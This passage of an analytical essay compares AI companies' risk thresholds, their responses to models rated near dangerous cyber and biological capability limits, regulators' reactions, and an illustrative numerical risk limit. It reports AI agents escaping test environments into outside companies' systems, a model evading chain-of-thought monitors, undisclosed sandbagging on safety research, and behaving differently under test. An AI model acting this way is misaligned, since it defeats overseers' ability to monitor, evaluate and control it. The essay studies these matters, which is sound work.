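| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | None ("foreseeable and material") | The company writes the plan and the state enforces it | Publish the plan, follow it and report incidents | Neither |
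| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | None ("unreasonable") | The company, then the courts | No release | Tolerability limit, before the agreed amendments |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Loss of human control | None | AI companies together, with no checker named | Proof of safeguards before passing each limit | Tolerability limit, with the level left blank |

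## What was done when AI systems reached those limits?

According to the popular summary of Buzan's work, some threats need immediate action. AI companies have announced several times that a model had reached one of their limits, or might have, so their responses can be examined, including how quickly they acted. The recorded measures from 2025 and 2026 were more ordinary than the emergency measures Buzan had in mind. Companies added safeguards, postponed some of their work and restricted access to their models, and public authorities gave advice or asked for information. Each response could still be paranoid or complacent in Buzan's sense, because people can overreact or underreact without declaring an emergency.

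### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had given any earlier model. It calls them AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic had designed them for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It hadn't established that Opus 4 had the ability, but it could no longer rule it out, so it activated the protections.

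One of Anthropic's tests shows why the question was hard to settle. The company gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and published the results in the system card for Opus 4, its report on how it tested the model. People who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. That is about 2.5 times as high, but each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). The test also scored only written plans, and producing a working weapon would take much more than a plan.

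The response took effect on the day of release because Anthropic had prepared it in advance. Programs called classifiers scanned conversations as they happened and blocked answers that could help someone build such a weapon. To protect the weights from theft, Anthropic used more than 100 security measures, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve some kinds of access. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the older protections.

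This was a reasonable precaution. The classifiers covered a narrow range of subjects, so most customers would never notice them, and Anthropic could have relaxed the protections later if better tests had shown they were unnecessary.

The charge of complacency concerns theft of the model's weights. About a week before the release, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the new protections but objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Whether the change made theft much more likely depends on how well Anthropic monitored its own staff, which outsiders could not check.

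### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

In August 2026 OpenAI was in a similar position with its forthcoming model Astra. This time the danger was cyberattacks, and the doubt lasted less than a month.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| 7 August | Announced this and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
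| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused after an earlier incident |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both also rated Critical |

A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI published its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on an existing test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the training data contained the answers. It built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws while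 taking it. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened web browser.

Irregular, an outside company that worked with OpenAI, found a similar jump. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed 140, so "Critical" doesn't mean that it could break into every system.

In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards and security the model would need. In August, it paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls and let the others continue under constant monitoring. This kept the promise if the controls it listed on 7 August counted as the required specification, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did.

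OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra was safe enough to release. It trained the model to refuse more requests for help with hacking. In a test of attempts to trick it, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, at least one would get past Astra about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59), and past GPT-5.6 Sol more than 99% of the time. As further safeguards, OpenAI used classifiers, watched high-risk accounts more closely, and ran a monitor that stops an agent when it appears to exceed its instructions. It gave a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities first.

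On the day of the release, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the last of these layers. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitors read. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responded that Astra also misbehaved less, receiving about half as many flags for serious misconduct as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended on the model's written reasoning, part of the drop could be due to Astra revealing less there.

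Outside testing led OpenAI to fix a weakness in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The biosecurity group SecureBio received the model three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that an early variant with the outer filters turned off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request. Variants with all their safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix would matter mainly if someone got past the filters.

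### The British institute's test

OpenAI itself had given Astra the rating. A company has some reason to avoid a label that brings delays and restrictions, but it may also want the label because it shows how capable its product is. More independent evidence came on 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest hacking test.

The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself. Earlier ranges contained a weak route that AISI had planted for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's new range, Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no planted route. The network belonged to a fictional company that did sensitive research. Each model received one goal, to gain administrative control of the research department's systems, and had to work out how to achieve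 it.

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve attempts are not many, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the real rate under these conditions is probably higher. The cost may matter more than the rate. At the median price, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for almost 60 attempts.

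*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats about the test, whose conditions favoured the models in several ways. The models ran without their safeguards, no security staff watched the network, and a standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services.

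Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access, and AISI thinks that a larger budget or a human partner could have improved their results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". Nobody knows which set of conditions mattered more. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the mistake helped.

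AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the condition about devising new attacks from a general goal. That makes it hard to call the August alarm paranoid. But the rating concerns what a model can do without safeguards, and OpenAI released Astra because it trusted its safeguards. AISI tested the model without them, so its results don't show whether that trust was justified.

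### What British officials did about the weaknesses

On the day AISI published, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, told organisations to reassess their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency wanted them to connect fewer systems to the internet and fix known flaws within hours. This is a kind of immediate action, but it relies on advice, and it reduces vulnerability without changing the models.

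The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had already described the problem as complacency. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes his warning about "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long". Horne's point was that attackers could now find and use these old weaknesses on a much larger scale. Organisations had left them unrepaired when finding them took a skilled person's time, but the risk of leaving them grew as the search became easier.

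Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September software makers were issuing repairs at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The rise began in the same month as Astra's release, but the agency mostly attributed it to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers were using familiar weaknesses, so the rise confirms Horne's warning about neglected repairs and doesn't show that Astra's safeguards failed.

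It does show the limits of any one company's safeguards. The makers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run these models and remove their restrictions. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that such models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. If that gap held, open models would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautioned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps, so defenders may have longer. In either case, OpenAI's restrictions are worth having, mainly because they give other people time to make repairs. Whether releasing Astra after 27 days was complacent depends partly on how well defenders use that time, and it is too early to know.

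### How the companies changed their promises

OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote their rules while their models were getting closer to the limits. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to releasing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "Medium" or lower. In April 2025 it replaced that score with a judgement that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers and chose to handle it through rules on how people may use its products. OpenAI presented the new version as clearer and more practical.

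Critics saw the new rules as a retreat. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, pointed out that the company had also dropped most of a promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its list of changes. It is impossible to say whether the 2023 rules would have kept Astra from the market, because that would have depended on how OpenAI scored the risk after safeguards, and the new rules did not require such a score.

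Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause, arguing that careless competitors would carry on regardless. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* that the change was understandable. But he worried that without thresholds that a model either crosses or doesn't, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

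Revising a rule doesn't prove bad faith. HSE also revised its guides, and adopted a stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations once designers could meet it. Changes deserve more suspicion when they loosen a rule just before it would have applied to a model. Anthropic's change to the rule on insiders fits that description best. The February rewrite also loosened a promise, although Anthropic argued for it openly and added regular reports on risk. OpenAI did better on this count with Astra, because in September it applied the definition of Critical it had announced in August, unchanged, to its own most capable model.

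In each case, the company could make the change alone. When HSE changed its figures, it had to consult the public, including people who lived near the plants. People who might suffer from an AI-enabled attack had no comparable chance to object before a company changed its rules, and may not have heard about the change until later.

### The European Commission's response

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained access to three other organisations during testing. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, though Astra had not been involved.

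Public authorities took longer to respond. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, gained its powers over such companies on 2 August. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as insisting that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

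*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was then preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were studying the companies' replies. If an investigation found a breach of the Act, the Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

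The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both companies were running tests when the incidents happened. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned this in October.

The Commission moved slowly compared with the industry. Between the July disclosure and the earliest date for a formal investigation, OpenAI paused training, resumed it and released at least three models that it rated Critical. This slowness was not necessarily complacency, because the incidents were over, the companies had reported them, and officials needed facts before accusing anyone. Finding a serious failure and doing nothing about it would suggest complacency. If the research exemption does cover the tests, the law would be more at fault than the Commission, because a model can be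 dangerous before anyone sells it. Britain's nuclear rules avoid this gap by requiring a licence before construction begins.

In the same September article, Martin reported that models from Google and Meta had reached real systems during security tests that summer. Yet the Commission's requests that became public in October went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Google and Meta incidents may have been less serious, or the Commission may have approached those two companies privately.

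### How far to trust the measurements

Forecasts of AI cyber ability have gone out of date quickly. AISI measures this ability by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that it can complete by itself with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had revised this to 4.7 months. Over one year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 (2^(12/8)) and the second by 5.9 (2^(12/4.7)), so a company that planned its safeguards around the first estimate would have prepared for tasks less than half as long as those its models could do. Newer models then exceeded the revised estimate as well.

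A model's success on a test is also more reliable evidence than its failure. A model that breaks into a well-defended network twelve times out of twelve clearly has the ability, at least under those conditions, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been given too little time or the wrong instructions. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with a larger budget or different prompting.

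A model may also perform below its ability. Before Astra's release, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being noticed when researchers told it to. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that a model had underperformed on safety research without disclosing it. A low score on a dangerous task is therefore weaker evidence that a model cannot do the task than it was when testers could assume the model was doing its best.

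This supports the cautious rule that both companies followed when they strengthened their protections before they had proof. In Anthropic's case, no existing test could have settled the matter. But a company can apply the rule only if it already suspects a problem. If a model hides an ability well enough, its makers may be confident that the ability is absent and not apply the rule.

Tests of how a model behaves have a different weakness, because models sometimes notice the test and may behave better when they do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems when they should have been solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a real improvement, but six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)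 to clarify how this test related to the model's training and to add that an absence of failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Rare failures are especially easy to miss. Suppose that an agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks. A hundred tests would probably miss the problem (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), but a million tasks would produce about 1,000 dangerous actions. Testers would need about 3,000 tests that closely resemble real use to be reasonably sure of seeing even one such failure.

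HSE dealt with unreliable software in nuclear stations by requiring a simpler system that could shut down the reactor if the software failed. OpenAI has a similar safeguard because Astra runs on its servers, where the company can cut off any user or stop any task. But OpenAI first has to notice that something is wrong, and it relies largely on monitors that Astra has sometimes evaded.

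## What would a threshold built from these parts look like in numbers?

None of the companies' limits includes a probability, so even a perfect test of a model could not show whether its risk was low enough. Baldwin's questions, the British regulator's figures and Buzan's two errors are enough to build a limit that includes one. The result is only an illustration. No regulator has adopted it, and several of its inputs are assumptions that others might replace.

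### One danger and one figure

Suppose the danger is a single attack or accident that kills 50 or more people and would not have happened without advanced AI. Baldwin thought his analysis applied at any level from one person to humanity. Here it has to apply to humanity, because AI companies have customers all over the world.

| Baldwin's question | Answer for the illustrative limit |
|---|---|
| Security for whom? | Everyone, whatever country they live in |
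| For which values? | Their lives |
| How much? | No more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of such an event each year |
| From what threats? | Misuse, accidents and loss of control, but not slow harms such as lost jobs |
| By what means? | Testing, safeguards, refusing to release a model, and better defences |
| At what cost? | Money for precautions, and benefits that arrive later |
| Over what period? | One year at a time |

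Terrorists can kill 50 people without AI, and those deaths don't count towards the limit. Koessler and colleagues add that the increase due to AI should be expressed as an absolute number, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. They think a twelve-month period may suit the yearly business cycle, but a biological weapon can take several years to develop. Anyone who assesses a model this year should therefore include the attacks it would make possible later.

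A yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 comes to about 2% over a century (1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02). Even below this limit, a developer would have to take every reasonably practicable precaution. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors how to apply this duty at chemical sites. It put the broadly acceptable region at a hundredth of the limit, or 1 in 500,000 a year here. It valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that a precaution might cost up to ten times its benefit before becoming grossly disproportionate.

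At the limit, an event that would kill 50 people would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year (50 ÷ 5,000). On the guidance's figures, a developer would have to pay up to £165,000 a year to eliminate that risk (0.01 × £1.65 million × 10), which is very little for a company that trains the most capable models. For an event that would kill a million people, the maximum would be £3.3 billion a year. The duty to take precautions therefore becomes much stronger as the possible death toll rises.

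### Ten developers and one limit

HSE wrote its figure for a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical plant one company controls on one site. Ten sites that each run a 1 in 5,000 risk a year mostly endanger different people, whereas AI developers all endanger the same people. If ten developers each ran that risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 500 a year (1 − 0.9998¹⁰ ≈ 0.002), or about 2% over a decade.

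*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of experts at Oxford, makes the same point, that "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively". For the total to stay at 1 in 5,000, each of the ten developers could run a risk of only 1 in 50,000. A developer that released five models a year could run only 1 in 250,000 per model. Regulators can divide or combine limits in this way, as they have for rocket launches in the United States. According to Koessler and colleagues, the launch rules once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the same in total.

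Adding up the shares is safe even if one flaw would make several companies' models fail together, because the chance of at least one disaster cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. But a disaster might also come from interactions between several companies' systems, which no single developer would include in its estimate. A regulator could hold back a fifth of the limit for such cases, leaving each developer a share of 1 in 62,500.

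The shares don't have to be equal, but every way of dividing them has a drawback. If everyone's share shrinks when an eleventh developer enters, the established companies have a reason to keep newcomers out. If the regulator auctions the shares, as some governments do with pollution permits, the richest company can buy the right to impose the most risk. And if one developer runs a 1 in 1,000 risk, the total is five times the limit even if the other nine reduce theirs to zero. Somebody therefore has to be able to stop a developer that exceeds its share.

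### From 50 deaths to extinction

The 1 in 5,000 figure covers every event that kills at least 50 people, including one that kills everybody. A limit for extinction should be stricter, and HSE's figures lead to two very different answers about how much stricter.

HSE's limit for any member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. If an event would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. The limit would therefore allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, or about 1% a century (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01).

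The other answer comes from extending the limit on large accidents so that yearly frequency multiplied by deaths always equals 0.01. For 8 billion deaths, that allows a chance of 1 in 800 billion a year (0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000), which is 80 million times stricter than the first answer.

The two limits are equal for an accident that kills 100 people, since 0.01 ÷ 100 is 1 in 10,000. Above that, the extended limit becomes stricter with every additional death, while the individual limit stays the same. At eight billion deaths, the extended limit is 80 million times stricter, because eight billion is 80 million times 100.

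HSE did not make this extension. Its withdrawn guidance drew such a line through the 50-death figure, but only for chemical sites, and even there its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Going from 50 deaths to 8 billion extends the line by a factor of 160 million. The slope also greatly affects the answer. On the steeper line that Koessler and colleagues report for Dutch nuclear sites, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 64 billion trillion a year.

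Regulators disagree even about much smaller accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the yearly chance regulators call acceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people. That chance ranges from 1 in a million, for moving dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for Swiss tunnels and fixed installations.

Neither answer counts future generations. If humanity faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction every year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting another 10,000 years (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). HSE says the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations might deserve extra weight, but that there is no general agreement on how much. Someone who expected a hundred future lives for each person alive today, and counted them all equally, would make the extended limit about a hundred times stricter.

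The extended limit is too strict to work with. An asteroid that killed a quarter of humanity once every 500,000 years, as in the earlier example, would exceed it by a factor of 400,000, and no test of an AI system could show that a risk was as low as 1 in 800 billion. But the individual limit is very lenient. It would permit an average of 800,000 deaths a year (8 billion ÷ 10,000), which no regulator would accept from any other industry. The 1 in 10,000 figure works best as an upper bound, because a risk of extinction above it is too high even by the more lenient limit.

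### When to sound the alarm

An emergency measure, such as seizing a company's data centres, needs a separate threshold. The two errors Buzan describes, paranoia and complacency, lead in practice to false alarms and missed threats. Anyone who can put a number on the harm from each can calculate the threshold, although Buzan did not.

Let p be the probability that a threat is real, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from missing a real threat. The average loss from acting is (1 − p) × F, because the action is wasted only if the threat is not real. The average loss from waiting is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M). If M is a thousand times F, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

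If p is the chance of a disaster this year, the threshold for emergency powers is about 1 in 1,000, five times the 1 in 5,000 limit. A risk between the two would justify withholding a model but not using emergency powers.

The threshold depends heavily on what the action costs. The table uses the guidance's figure of £1.65 million per death, but the costs of the action are invented.

| Emergency action | Cost of a false alarm | Harm if the threat is real | Act if the probability is above |
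|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one model for a day | £1 million | 50 deaths (£82.5 million) | 1.2% |
| Shut down a country's AI services for a month | £10 billion | 50 deaths (£82.5 million) | 99.2% |
| Shut down a country's AI services for a month | £10 billion | 1 million deaths (£1.65 trillion) | 0.6% |

A false alarm can also cause deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters think rapid progress could bring over a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine can't yet eradicate. Suppose that a long, unnecessary halt to AI development would cause a million deaths by delaying treatments. A halt would be worthwhile if the probability of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people were above about 1 in 8,000. For a disaster that would kill one million, the probability would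 have to be above 50%.

The rule breaks down as M grows without bound. For someone who considers extinction infinitely bad, perhaps because it would prevent countless future lives, the threshold falls to zero. Any story about extinction would then justify any emergency measure, regardless of the evidence.

Part of the problem is that the rule leaves out the risk that emergency action itself causes a catastrophe. An attack on another country's data centres could start a nuclear war, and a government with emergency powers might never give them up. Let q be the chance that the action causes a catastrophe as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. The threshold becomes (F + qM)/(F + M), and as M grows it approaches q instead of zero. If q is 0.5% and M is a thousand times F, the threshold is about 0.6%. If the action also has only a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe, the threshold doubles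 to about 1.2%.

This makes the choice of action as important as the size of the threat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a globally coordinated halt and cites AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe. Someone who accepts that figure has a strong case for a negotiated halt, which would be unlikely to start a war, but a much weaker case for enforcing a halt with missiles, because q would be far higher.

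### Allowing for slow responses

If a government waits to act until a growing risk reaches the limit, the risk will exceed the limit before the response takes effect. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk doubles every four months, and an effective response takes twelve months. The risk will double three times in those twelve months, reaching eight times its starting level, so the government has to start when the risk is 1 in 80,000 a year. In general, the trigger is the limit divided by 2^(T/d), where T is the response time and d is the doubling time.

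| Doubling time | Response time | Start acting at |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 12 months | 1 in 28,000 |
| 4 months | 12 months | 1 in 80,000 |
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2 months | 12 months | 1 in 640,000 |

Nobody has measured how fast the risk from AI is growing. AISI's estimate that cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months suggests a four-month doubling is possible, but ability and risk can grow at different rates. The response time is easier to control, as Anthropic showed by preparing its protections for Claude Opus 4 in advance. If risk doubled every four months, a government that cut its response time from twelve months to four could wait until the risk was four times as high before acting.

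The starting point also needs a safety buffer, which Caputo and colleagues recommend making larger where measurements are less reliable and where the possible harm is more severe. Applying all these steps to the limit for 50 deaths gives a demanding threshold.

| Step | Yearly chance of 50 or more deaths |
|---|---|
| Limit for all developers together | 1 in 5,000 |
| Share for each of ten developers | 1 in 50,000 |
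| Trigger if risk doubles every four months and a response takes twelve | 1 in 400,000 |
| Trigger if the estimate might also be ten times too low | 1 in 4 million |

A risk of 1 in 4 million is far below the emergency threshold of 0.1%, so the right response is ordinary preparation, such as building better safeguards and drafting the necessary laws.

### How the limits compare with current estimates

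Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI are mostly far above these limits, and they vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high figures.

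The same paper shows how much the answer depends on who is asked and how the question is worded. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question. These people had chosen to attend an event about the danger, their question added a reference to "unimpeded" development, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number. AI had also advanced considerably since the earlier survey.

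Asking AI models doesn't help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the question the researchers were asked. The models' median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, whereas the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right, because they probably learned from many of the same texts, including reports of expert surveys.

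*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2025 Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered the same questions over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. They judged that, without new precautions, 18 of 24 AI risks were each more than 10% likely to have a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. With practical precautions, five risks remained above 10%. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, a hundred times the illustrative limit of 1 in 5,000. But the study's examples of catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so some of these outcomes might not involve any deaths.

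Estimates that cover a fixed period are easier to compare with a yearly limit on extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier study that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12%.

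Much higher figures have appeared since. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The table converts these estimates to yearly chances by assuming the risk is the same every year, and includes Christiano's estimate from November 2026.

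| Estimate | Yearly chance | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics: 0.12% by 2100 | About 1 in 62,000 | One-sixth of the limit |
| Concerned experts: 20% by 2100 | About 1 in 340 | 30 times the limit |
| Christiano: about 10% over the next year | 1 in 10 | 1,000 times the limit |
| Williams: 70% in three years | About 1 in 3 | More than 3,000 times the limit |

The comparison is rough because a takeover or an existential catastrophe might leave many people alive. The researchers' median estimate of 5% has no stated time frame, but it would meet the limit only if the risk were spread over more than 500 years.

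Under the individual limit, the risk is tolerable by the sceptics' estimate but not by the concerned experts', so the decision depends on who is right about the facts. Under the extended limit of 1 in 800 billion, even the sceptics' estimate is about 13 million times too high. A society that adopted the extended limit would have to stop unless it was almost certain that AI could not cause extinction.

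### Are these probabilities too uncertain to use?

Many people would object to basing policy on figures that differ by a factor of thousands. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection, because there have been few incidents to learn from, nobody fully understands why AI systems fail, and companies and governments each hold information that the other lacks. HSE met the same objection to its nuclear estimates and published them anyway, because it believed people should have an accurate account of the dangers around them.

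Breaking a disaster into steps can make an estimate easier to check, and Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate each step. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, acquiring the germ, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. If each step has a 1 in 10 chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the whole attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵), well below the limit of 1 in 5,000. If the chance at each step is really 1 in 5, the attack has about a 1 in 3,100 chance (0.2⁵), which is 32 times higher and over the limit, even though each estimate was off by only a factor of two.

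A range therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, and it can still settle some cases. If a model's estimated risk lies between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50, it is too high wherever the true value falls in that range. If the range crosses the limit, the average matters, and high estimates affect an average much more than low ones. Being unsure whether to believe the sceptics or the concerned experts is a poor reason for a minister to ignore the danger, because the average risk falls below 1 in 10,000 a year only if the minister is more than 97% confident that the sceptics are right.

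Capability thresholds avoid some of the difficulty, but someone still has to decide how much capability is too much. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely it is to do so. When even a range would be meaningless, as it may be for loss of control, Caputo and colleagues suggest describing scenarios in advance. The full scenario would mark the highest level of danger, and early signs of it would mark lower levels. For example, a model that hid its reasoning from monitors might trigger stronger controls long before any model escaped.

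Another reply is to put the burden of proof on the developer, as Britain does with nuclear operators. A model whose risk is unknown then stays off the market until the developer shows that it is safe enough, whereas it could be sold if the regulator had to show that it was dangerous. The developer can't prove safety from a good record alone, because it would need about 15,000 years without a disaster (3 × 5,000) to be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 1 in 5,000. It would have to explain why its safeguards would work, and a strict regulator might never be satisfied.

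A regulator can sometimes do without a number. HSE says it will consider banning an activity if there is no control measure "that one could feel confident would work in practice". Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer and is very hard to contain, for this kind of reason. Caputo and colleagues similarly conclude that an extremely capable AI model may be too dangerous to release, whatever its safeguards, if attackers can remove or get round them. Such bans are rare in Britain, and HSE attributes this partly to technology that can now control most risks. AI developers can't yet make that claim with the same confidence.

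### Who can consent for everyone else?

Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not settle who may accept it. At Canvey Island, ministers answerable to Parliament accepted it. HSE intended its figure for 50 deaths particularly for cases where there is some choice about accepting the hazard. Most people have no such choice about advanced AI, because even someone who never uses a chatbot could be caught in an epidemic that somebody else started with a chatbot's help.

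Caputo and colleagues think governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, and that companies should not "simply dictate" it. They suggest starting with surveys, or with the risks people already take in daily life. Surveys could at least show what people think, but daily behaviour is a poor guide. Someone who uses an AI model to write letters has agreed to very little, and may never have heard that its maker warned investors about extinction.

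An elected government has a better claim to consent for its citizens, including those who voted against it, because they can remove it and change the rules. It has no such claim for people abroad. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if Congress accepted a risk of extinction from American companies, it would be doing so mostly for people who can't vote in American elections. An agreement among many governments would be fairer, although some of those governments don't represent their people either.

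Future generations can't consent to the risk, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate. A strict limit is the main protection for people who can't agree to a risk or escape it. That is a reason to set the limit for extinction well below 1 in 10,000, and to leave the decision to someone other than the companies that profit from taking the risk.
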